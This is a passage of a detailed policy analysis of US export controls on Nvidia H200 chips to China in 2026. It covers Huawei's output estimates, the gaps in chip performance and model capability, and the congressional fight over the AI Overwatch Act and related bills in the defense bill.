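McGuire's main conclusion still holds, because Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and would be only 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. McGuire's high case for 2026 was also 4 percent.

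Other Chinese companies add to the total. Huawei made up about 78 percent of the Chinese-designed computing power in ChinaTalk's count. If that share held in 2026, national output would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported a JP Morgan estimate that Cambricon could get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in 2026.

#### The memory bottleneck

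Some forecasts of China's chip production are much higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a working AI chip also needs memory. McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory.

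Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory Huawei could obtain:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of a more ordinary type | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only about one in six Huawei chips uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, so Huawei's production could fall in 2027 unless it finds another supply. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028. McGuire's middle case is about one million in 2027, based on an assumed output of two million Ascend 950s, each about half as fast as an H100.

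Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). This is evidence against a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein, reported by Wccftech, that Chinese production would exceed domestic demand.

#### The performance gap

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit calculations almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and that the gap between the companies' best chips will grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027. McGuire had independently forecast a 17-fold gap by late 2027. The gap is mainly due to manufacturing. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

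Huawei is trying to compensate by linking more chips and releasing new ones faster. Peddie reports that it moved up the launch of the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months. McGuire expected the 960 to be the first Huawei chip to beat the H200 in both computing power and memory speed. An earlier launch would weaken the case that China needs the H200 only if Huawei could make the 960 in large numbers.

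Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in running finished models (inference), where memory bandwidth often matters more. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's 950DT would give a buyer about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia B300. Beijing's reported instruction to use Chinese chips for inference and Nvidia H200s for training fits this difference.

### What H200 imports would add

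The effect of the H200 decision depends almost entirely on how many chips reach China. The table compares four quantities of H200s with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output and with ChinaTalk's total for China.

| H200s delivered | Where the number comes from | Relative to Huawei's 2026 output | Relative to China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | Rough figure implied by Nvidia's sales through October 2026 | 8 percent | 2.5 percent |
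| 200,000 | Upper limit of the approvals Beijing reportedly planned in July | 23 percent | 7 percent |
| 900,000 | Roughly the cap in the January rule | 102 percent | 32 percent |
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario | 341 percent | 107 percent |

McGuire's scenario dates from December 2025, before BIS set the cap. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated the cap at about 890,000 chips and still projected a serious boost to Chinese AI.

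How much 900,000 H200s would add to China's supply depends on the estimate of Chinese output. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) calculates that one million H200s would be about four times what China could make in 2026, which implies domestic output of roughly 250,000. On that estimate, 900,000 H200s would roughly quintuple China's new supply. Khawam's figures imply output of about 450,000, so the same sales would triple it. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000, so the sales would roughly double Huawei's contribution, which would still be a large increase for a single year.

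American companies would keep a large lead in new chips under the cap. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If China also received 900,000 H200s, the ratio would fall to about 13. Without a cap, the lead could nearly disappear. IFP separately estimated that, of the computing power produced in 2026, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much as China with no exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales.

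The chips that arrived in 2026 added little to China's total. Opponents were right about what large sales could do, but Beijing's import limits kept sales small.

### How short Chinese developers are

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Lin Junyang of Alibaba, as quoted by FDD Action, said in January that American computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours" (10 to 100 times). Another Chinese scientist, whom Pottinger quoted to Congress, said the gap with the United States "might even be widening". According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper.

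The companies' actions in 2026 are stronger evidence than their statements. IFP reports that they had ordered more than two million H200s by January. In July, the developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model because it did not have enough chips to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). A company is unlikely to turn away paying customers just to influence American policy.

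The November rule on remote access made the problem worse. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One source said the rule could delay the model until 2027.

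Chips are only part of the explanation. Chinese companies have also relied on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing this, and the same source said their safeguards were partly responsible for Z.AI's delay. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models three to four times its size. A chip shortage gives developers a strong reason to make their models more efficient in this way.

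### How far Chinese models trail

If computing power decided everything, Chinese models would be far behind. In late 2026 the best ones were only months behind.

| Measure | Model | Behind the best American models by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General capability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best models with public weights, from any country | 4 months |
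| General capability, April 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, 93 days. It takes an open model's score on a standard index and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The gap has widened since then because it grows every day until a better open model appears. American companies may also have reached the same score earlier with unreleased models.

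The other measures use different tests and dates. Epoch AI compares models by its own index, while CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a suite of benchmarks. Most of these comparisons cover models with public weights, so they would not include a better model that a Chinese company kept private.

Opinions about the gap have swung with each release. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. By late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* said that the limits on chips and distillation had put China's AI industry in serious trouble.

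A small gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because catching up takes less computing power than leading. Followers can copy methods that others have already tested and learn from the leader's models. The gap also doesn't measure how many customers a company can serve. Moonshot had one of the world's best models in July but still ran short of chips to run it.

But the small gap weakens McGuire's claim that America's lead rests entirely on its advantage in computing power. An advantage of roughly 26 to 1 in new chips gave American developers a lead of three to eight months. If security depends on that lead, export controls protect it less than the difference in chip production suggests.

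### Whether denial speeds up Huawei

Huawei has gained customers from Nvidia's retreat. It expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from about 95 percent to zero. In June, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reported that the Chinese companies would gain still more of the market. Huawei is also looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

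Huawei's revenue grew in a year when Washington allowed H200 sales, which complicates the argument for selling. American permission did not keep the market open for Nvidia, because Beijing held back most of the chips and wanted buyers to order Chinese ones too.

Extra demand also would not have raised Huawei's output in 2026, because Huawei already had more orders than it could fill. Memory and manufacturing limited its production, and American controls on memory and chipmaking machines would restrict both whether or not Nvidia sold H200s. Over several years, however, revenue from the extra demand could pay for new factories and research, so blocking H200 sales could still help Huawei.

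The best argument for Sacks's view is about software. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, have improved for years because leading AI companies use them and report problems. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei's rival system, CANN, as export controls push more of their work onto Huawei's chips. So far the effect is small. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete the training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

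Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* suggests that H200 sales could slow China's move to its own chips. They probably would if Chinese companies could buy freely, but Beijing controls the imports and can admit enough H200s to help its AI developers while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei.

### Whether reliance gives Washington leverage

The November rule is the clearest evidence that Washington has leverage. Moonshot's fear that its releases will take twice as long shows how much a leading Chinese developer depends on American chips. But some of that leverage comes from scarcity. If Moonshot owned several hundred thousand H200s, losing its rented chips would hurt less. Washington can block further sales and servicing, but it cannot easily take back chips already sold.

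Using chip sales as leverage also encourages China to reduce its dependence on American chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis of Chinese commentary, found that some writers wanted to buy H200s to avoid falling behind, while others feared becoming dependent on America again. The skeptics' main example was the H20 ban, which hurt Chinese companies that had built systems around the chip. A promise of steady supply might persuade them, but that ban, its reversal and the new rule on remote access make such a promise hard to believe.

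### The military-use argument

Nobody seriously disputes that AI chips have military uses. Mast listed command and control, intelligence, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and nuclear modernization. Keith Self, a Texas Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement that the chips that train leading models "can just as easily power military targeting". It is harder to judge how much H200 sales would add to what the Chinese military can already do.

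The evidence about the buyers is mixed. In his statement, Mast called Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba direct contractors without giving evidence, though Tencent is on the Defense Department's list of military companies. Even a company with military customers could use a particular shipment of chips for shopping recommendations or chatbots.

Kratsios's argument that China already has enough chips for military work is strong for specialized systems. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that there were about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China before the H200 deliveries. If the military took 1 percent, it would have about 18,000, nearly twice the number of H200s that each of several large internet companies had reportedly received by November. The government could presumably give the military first claim on scarce chips, so a shortage would affect commercial users first.

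The argument against sales is stronger when it concerns the models that companies train on the chips. If H200s helped Alibaba build a better general model, the military could use that model for planning, programming or cyberattacks even if a license condition barred it from using the chips. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so the military could download them without a contract.

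Cyber skill is one militarily useful capability that outsiders can measure. A joint test by British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the latest leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cyber skills than Raschka found in general capability. More computing power might help Chinese developers close the gap, but neither test measured the effect of additional chips.

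### American buyers and Nvidia's revenue

Each chip sold to China may mean one fewer for Americans, depending on whether Nvidia has already made it. In March 2026, IFP examined chips already made and chips not yet made separately.

For chips in stock, it found only weak evidence of a conflict. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March. Sales of new H100s and H200s outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. However, Chinese buyers were paying about $27,000 per chip, less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that sellers asked online in the United States, so some American customers might have bought the chips at the lower price.

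For new chips, the evidence of a conflict was strong. The H200 and the more powerful B200 use the same kind of memory, which manufacturers could not make fast enough. IFP calculated that the memory for 100,000 H200s could instead go into about 75,000 B200s. By the export rules' measure of computing power, Americans would lose more than China gained:

China gains: 100,000 × 15,832 ≈ 1.6 billion

Americans lose: 75,000 × 36,000 = 2.7 billion

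The American loss is about 1.7 times the Chinese gain. Nvidia's decisions support this reasoning. In early March, while waiting for Beijing's approval, Nvidia reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to Rubin chips for American customers.

By November, however, selling the finished H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong to mainland companies would use no new memory or factory capacity. Nvidia could in theory sell them to American buyers instead, but US demand for new H200s had been weak.

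#### What the revenue is worth

The same shortage weakens the argument that Chinese revenue pays for American research. At $27,000 each, 100,000 H200s would bring in $2.7 billion. If 75,000 B200s sold for about $40,000 each, Epoch AI's figure for the newer B300, they would bring in $3 billion. As long as American customers want every chip Nvidia can make, producing H200s for China would add little or nothing to the company's income.

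Selling finished stock is different. The roughly 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the reported price, but that is only 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in one quarter. Actual sales to China were about 2 percent of that revenue, so Nvidia was not short of money for research without them.

Sales to China could matter more to Nvidia in the long run. McGuire notes that they made up 20 to 25 percent of its revenue before the controls. If chip production caught up with demand, a market that size could pay for a lot of research. But to regain it, Nvidia would need permission to sell chips newer than the H200, and Beijing would have to let companies buy them freely.

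### Which companies gain from sales

Nvidia and AMD would gain the most because they could sell to both American and Chinese AI companies. They would also have Chinese customers to turn to if American demand fell.

AI developers have nearly the opposite interest, because companies like Anthropic benefit when Chinese models are slower to develop or more expensive to run. Amodei's attack on the sales coincided with Anthropic's commercial interest, just as Huang's defense of them coincided with Nvidia's. OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly mixed motives for blocking distillation, because doing so protects both their investment and the American lead.

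Developers and cloud companies also compete with Chinese buyers for chips. Microsoft said in January 2026 that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which need some of the same scarce memory, packaging or factory capacity as the H200. The Business Times reported that after the November rule, data centers in Asia began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, although other causes may have contributed.

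Amodei could profit from a ban and Huang from chip sales, which is a reason to check each company's claims. Amodei could still be right about the danger, and Huang about Huawei's software.

### Which premises the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for the opponents' claims that China is short of computing power and that its factories cannot fill the gap through 2027. Estimates of Huawei's output vary severalfold, but Huawei's admission, the H200 orders and Moonshot's pause all point to a shortage. The claim that Americans lose out is also well supported for newly made chips, but not for those already in stock.

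The evidence weakens the claim that China will get computing power anyway, at least in the quantities its developers want. China has obtained a great deal through smuggling and rental, but Washington has started to restrict rental, and smuggled chips are hard to maintain. The revenue argument is weak while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. The leverage argument is only partly right. Chinese developers depend on American chips, but Beijing is unwilling to let that dependence grow.

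It is unclear how much additional H200s would help the Chinese military, because no published estimate separates their effect from that of the chips China already has. It is also unclear whether withholding chips will make Huawei a stronger competitor in the 2030s. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be at most 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. That forecast depends on how quickly China learns to make advanced chipmaking machines and whether Chinese developers improve Huawei's software enough that people choose to use it.

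## The Senate bill and the annual defense bill, February to October 2026

After the January 21 committee vote, supporters of the AI Overwatch Act (H.R. 6875) could try to pass it through both chambers as a separate bill or attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades and has used it for export controls before, including in 2018. But a similar measure took that route in 2025 and failed.

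### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers of advanced AI chips ahead of buyers in countries of concern. Jim Banks sponsored it and later introduced the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its fiscal 2026 defense bill. It had supporters in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it, as Roll Call reported. The White House also lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

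The act would not have limited what China could buy once American customers had bought what they wanted. American customers wanted every Blackwell chip Nvidia could make, so the act would have come close to banning sales of those chips to China. It might have had little effect on sales of the H200, which few Americans were still ordering. The AI Overwatch Act, by contrast, would require notice to Congress even for chips that no American buyer wanted.

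Banks claimed a partial victory in a July 2026 press release, saying that the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act had gone into the January rule on H200 sales (published by the Indiana radio station WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The claim is fair in that the rule has a condition protecting American orders, but BIS can drop that condition at any time.

The GAIN AI Act's failure showed that a provision can be in the Senate's defense bill and still not become law. The two chambers negotiate the final text, and House leaders and the White House can get a provision removed during those negotiations even if most senators voted for it.

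### H.R. 6875 and S. 4456

H.R. 6875 appears not to have advanced on its own beyond the Foreign Affairs Committee. After ordering a bill reported, a committee must file a written report before the bill can go on the House calendar, and it is unclear whether the Foreign Affairs Committee did so. By late August, House leaders had not held a floor vote on the bill, and its supporters were still asking them to pass it.

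Banks introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30. It had two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker page *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026). Counting Banks, three senators from each party sponsored the bill, whereas all 15 cosponsors of the House bill in January were Republicans.

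Banks's main ally was Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, though the two disagree on most economic questions. They led a group of senators who wanted S. 4456 and two other chip bills added to the annual defense bill. Unlike Mast's bill, S. 4456 did not provide for Congress to block a sale by joint resolution.

### Mast's amendment to the House defense bill

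The House Armed Services Committee approved the defense bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800, on June 4. The vote was 44 to 12 after a 14-hour meeting, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. By June 16, Mast had filed the AI Overwatch Act as an amendment to the bill, number 49 on the list in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026).

The amendment had 36 cosponsors, more than twice as many as the bill had in January. The four Democrats were Meeks, Kamlager-Dove, Sherman and Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island. The Republicans included Michael McCaul of Texas, Mast's predecessor as chair of Foreign Affairs, and Warren Davidson, who had complained in January about influencers spreading lies. Two cosponsors, the delegates from Guam and American Samoa, cannot vote on final passage of a bill.

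The June 27 text published by the U.S. House of Representatives also had a section written for a defense bill. It would require the secretary of defense to report to Congress within 180 days, and every year after that, on how the Chinese military uses AI, including how it exploits access to American and allied chips. The report would be unclassified apart from an optional annex. Both sides in the H200 dispute had argued about military use with very little public evidence.

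#### Whether the amendment got a vote

For a major bill, the House Rules Committee writes a resolution, called a rule, that sets the terms of debate and lists the amendments members may offer. The House must adopt the rule before it can take up the bill. On June 29 the committee allowed more than 300 amendments to the defense bill and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*.

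The House Rules Committee allowed two amendments led by Mast but left out number 49, the one on chips. One of the two would remove a limit on how many days of unused leave the military can pay for, and the other would order a study comparing the workloads of service members and civilians. In July the committee wrote a second rule, which again allowed those two amendments and left out the one on chips.

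The amendment numbers can mislead because the committee renumbers the amendments it allows. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which records what happened to each amendment on the floor, lists "Amendment No 49" as a proposal by Tom Barrett of Michigan about a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

The committee's lists do not explain why it excluded Mast's amendment, but several possible reasons do not fit. Mast submitted his amendment on time, and the committee accepted many late ones. The first five amendments on the July list missed the June 18 deadline, and all came from Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who still voted against the defense bill. The committee did not bar the subject either. It allowed an amendment by Darin LaHood, one of the AI Overwatch Act's original cosponsors, to stop the Pentagon from buying certain semiconductors made on Chinese silicon carbide wafers,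 and another on protecting AI data centers from foreign spies.

Nor is it likely that the amendment lacked votes. About 205 Democrats and 220 Republicans voted on the defense bill in July, so 213 votes would have been a majority. Every Democrat who voted in committee in January had supported the AI Overwatch Act. If all 205 had supported it again, Mast would have needed eight Republicans, and the amendment had 31 Republican sponsors with full voting rights, including Mast:

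205 + 31 = 236

Some Democrats might have voted no, but the amendment could have lost more than 20 of these votes and still passed. The Rules Committee, which the majority party's leaders effectively control, may have left it out for that reason. Speaker Mike Johnson had good reason to avoid a vote in which dozens of Republicans would join the Democrats against Trump's chip policy. No public statement by Johnson confirms this explanation, but it accounts for the omission better than timing, subject or support does.

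### The failed rule and the July vote

On June 30 the House voted 215 to 210 to end debate on the first rule (Legilist, 2026), but then rejected the rule itself, 198 to 224. Fourteen Republicans and every Democrat who voted opposed it, according to Defense Daily's *House Heads For Recess Without Moving On NDAA After Procedural Vote Fails*. If those 14 had voted with their party, the rule would have passed, 212 to 210. Republican leaders then canceled the remaining votes and sent members home for the Independence Day holiday.

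The rule failed because of a dispute over the SAVE Act, not chips. The act would require people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote. Trump wanted Congress to pass it, and House leaders planned to attach it to the defense bill. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, first pushed for this but then voted against the rule. She thought the leaders' method would let the Senate strip out the SAVE Act too easily, according to Breaking Defense's *House GOP defectors tank procedural vote to bring NDAA to floor* (2026).

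Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, put the chance of the SAVE Act surviving in the final defense bill at "zero percent", as quoted in NOTUS's *Johnson's Defense Bill Gamble Collapses*. McGovern was a partisan opponent of the act, but the Senate vote count supported his prediction, because the final text would need 60 votes and Republicans did not have that many.

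The second rule ordered the House clerk to add the text of the SAVE Act to the defense bill after passage. The House adopted that rule and passed the defense bill on July 22 by 219 to 206. Six Democrats voted for the bill and seven Republicans against it, MeriTalk reported. The seven included Luna and Elijah Crane of Arizona, a cosponsor of Mast's chip amendment.

The main AI provisions in the House bill concerned the Pentagon's own systems. One would set up a program to track and fix failures and security flaws in the military's AI. The bill did not include the AI Overwatch Act, so Mast now depended on the Senate to bring his proposal into the final negotiations.

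### Three chip bills in the Senate

The Senate had more trouble than the House. On July 14, Republican leaders tried to begin debate on the Senate's defense bill but got 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 they needed. Democrats voted against starting debate, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's total funding.

Banks announced the same day that he had "secured" the AI Overwatch Act's place in the Senate's defense bill. The act was in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer on the floor. His claim was premature because the Senate has to adopt that package before it becomes part of the bill, and on July 14 it had refused even to start debating the bill. The Senate had taken no further step by the time the House passed its version eight days later.

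The announcement still mattered because leaders usually put a measure in a manager's amendment only if senior members of both parties accept it. Negotiators can also write the final defense bill without the Senate passing its own version, as they did in 2021, 2022 and 2024. In such years, they can treat a manager's amendment as a statement of what senators want.

The package also included the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted on July 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three bills with bipartisan support.

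#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Dutch and Japanese companies sell these machines under their own governments' rules. If a Japanese company sells a machine that its American competitor is barred from selling, the Chinese factory still gets its equipment and the American company loses the order. Because the machines expand what Chinese factories can make, gaps in allied controls could matter more over several years than a single shipment of H200s.

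#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad to catch smugglers. Export licenses do little against smuggling, because a smuggler either does not apply for one or lies about where the chips are going. Tracking could show that a server sold to a company in Malaysia had ended up in Shenzhen. It could also help with licensed sales, where the main worry was that buyers would move H200s after delivery. But tracking a chip's location would not show who is using it over the internet.

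Tracking could also reduce chip sales to China. Beijing had already raised security objections to the H20, and a legal duty to report where chips are would give it a stronger reason to tell Chinese companies not to buy them.

#### How the three fit together

The bills deal with different sources of China's computing power. The shares in the table come from ChinaTalk's estimates, which count chips acquired over several years.

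| Source of computing power | Share of China's total | Bill aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 16 percent | AI Overwatch Act |
| Smuggling | 16 percent | Chip Security Act |
| Chinese chip companies | 32 percent | MATCH Act |
| Rental abroad | 36 percent | None directly |

The AI Overwatch Act drew the most attention, although legal purchases were one of the two smaller sources. But those purchases could have grown quickly. The roughly 900,000 H200s that the January rule might allow would have provided nearly twice the computing power of all the legal purchases in ChinaTalk's count.

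The package mostly missed rental, the largest source. According to Banks's summary, the July text would require the Commerce Department to certify that a sale will not give unauthorized parties remote access to the chips. This requirement would apply to licensed sales to buyers tied to a country of concern, but not to rentals from unrelated foreign companies.

The same summary lists certifications that follow the January rule fairly closely: no harm to American supply, no diversion of factory capacity, and no breach of existing limits on users and uses. It does not mention the broader certifications in S. 4456 about national security and the American lead in computing power. If the negotiators removed those, Commerce could approve an H200 sale much more easily, because it would mainly be certifying conditions that its own rule already imposed.

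### Pressure on the negotiators

Technology companies opposed all three bills but lobbied differently on each, according to the news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Their interests probably explain much of the difference. Nvidia and AMD had the most to lose from the AI Overwatch Act. Chipmakers also had reason to dislike the Chip Security Act, since tracking could affect their sales worldwide, not only in China. The MATCH Act mattered most to companies that make chipmaking machines, and some American ones might have welcomed limits on their foreign competitors.

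In mid-July the White House still had not said publicly what it thought of the three bills, despite Sacks's post in January. The senators who wrote the Senate package hoped for its support, or at least presented their work as supporting the administration. Banks described the AI Overwatch Act as a way "to reinforce President Trump’s policy" of keeping the best chips from China. By August 27 the White House opposed all three bills, according to Chalfant's (2026) Semafor report, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*.

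The administration had a clear reason to oppose the AI Overwatch Act, since Mast's text would have canceled the H200 licenses it had issued. Its reason for opposing the other two measures is less clear, because neither would block a sale that Trump had approved. It probably objected because all three would write into law policies that the president could otherwise trade away. For instance, if Congress had written the 2025 controls on chip design software into law, Trump could not have dropped them during the dispute over rare earth magnets.

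Conservative supporters of the bills responded on August 27, when three groups wrote to Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise asking them to make sure the final defense bill included the "urgently needed bills". The groups were American Compass, which had backed Mast's bill since December; the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group; and Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation. They argued that it was "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips and machines they needed to challenge American dominance.

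Heritage Action was the most useful name on the letter. In January the campaign on X had told Republicans that the AI Overwatch Act was a Democratic plot against Trump, an accusation that was hard to make against one of the best-known lobbying groups on the American right. The groups were also right to write to Johnson and Scalise. Senior senators had already put the bills in their package, while the House had passed a defense bill without the AI Overwatch Act after its Rules Committee refused to allow a vote. Johnson and Scalise could not easily keep the bills out of the Senate's version, but they could ask negotiators to remove them in the final talks, as opponents of the GAIN AI Act had successfully done the year before.

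Senate Democrats were blocking the defense bill over Iran and spending, although they did not object to the chip package it contained. Three of them had cosponsored S. 4456, and Warren was one of the package's leading advocates. As long as they held out, the Senate could not vote on the chip provisions, and the White House had more time to work against the package.

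## Nvidia's crisis and the final defense bill talks, November and December 2026

In early November 2026, while the final defense bill was still unfinished, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company that worked with Nvidia, of helping China obtain restricted AI chips. US authorities also suspect the former executive of spying for Beijing, which Beijing denies. Huang says he doesn't believe either suspicion. He resigned in the second week of November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23.

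### From the scandal to the chip bills

Lawmakers linked the affair to export controls before Huang resigned. On November 9, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren said in a joint statement that the affair made their security concerns "even more urgent". They called on Congress to put "key bills like the AI Overwatch Act" into the defense bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). The two senators had already asked the Commerce Department in March to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licenses for China.

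Tracking under the Chip Security Act would address the Megaspeed allegations more directly than the AI Overwatch Act would. Chips sold to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, are suspected of ending up serving China without the license that a sale to China requires. The AI Overwatch Act mainly covers sales for which an exporter applies for a license and names a buyer tied to a country of concern. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent company, the June 27 text would not have required notice to Congress before Nvidia's chips went there. Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who introduced the Chip Security Act in the House with Bill Huizenga, used the news to call for its passage.

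The scandal matters to the AI Overwatch Act mainly because the January rule on H200 sales relies heavily on exporters' certifications. If Congress trusts Nvidia less, it has more reason to seek its own review of each sale. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, later asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

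The most important change was in the House. In the summer, the Rules Committee had kept Brian Mast's chip amendment off the floor, and conservative groups had written to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for his help. On November 12, Johnson told reporters that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw a "developing consensus in Congress" for it, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). He did not commit to a particular bill in those remarks, but he was now endorsing the purpose of measures he had been in a position to get removed.

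By then lawmakers were promoting four bills. The fourth was the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more of these chips because they feared new limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its own rule on these rentals a week later.

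The scandal also weakened the bill's opponents in the administration. Lawmakers criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist and asked whether his department was supervising Nvidia's exports properly. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that senior White House officials were considering whether to push Lutnick out. The criticism matters for the bill because Lutnick's department would write the certifications that Congress would rely on.

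Chris MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, said the remaining hurdle was "getting the White House onboard". He argued that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the White House. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, had opposed the measures, saying they could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy. The council's spokeswoman declined to comment on the scandal, and Nvidia declined to comment.

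### The hearing of December 3

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He was the only witness at a hearing on "Oversight of U.S. Export Controls", according to the committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

Huang told Scott that, "regretfully", he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Until the Justice Department brought smuggling indictments in 2025, Huang and Nvidia had argued that no such smuggling was taking place, according to The Straits Times.

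Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud providers, and Huang thought the diversion happened after that. He said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not sending chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were sending them to China or would do so. That could be true even if some customers were diverting chips, because it depends on what Nvidia believed at the time. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

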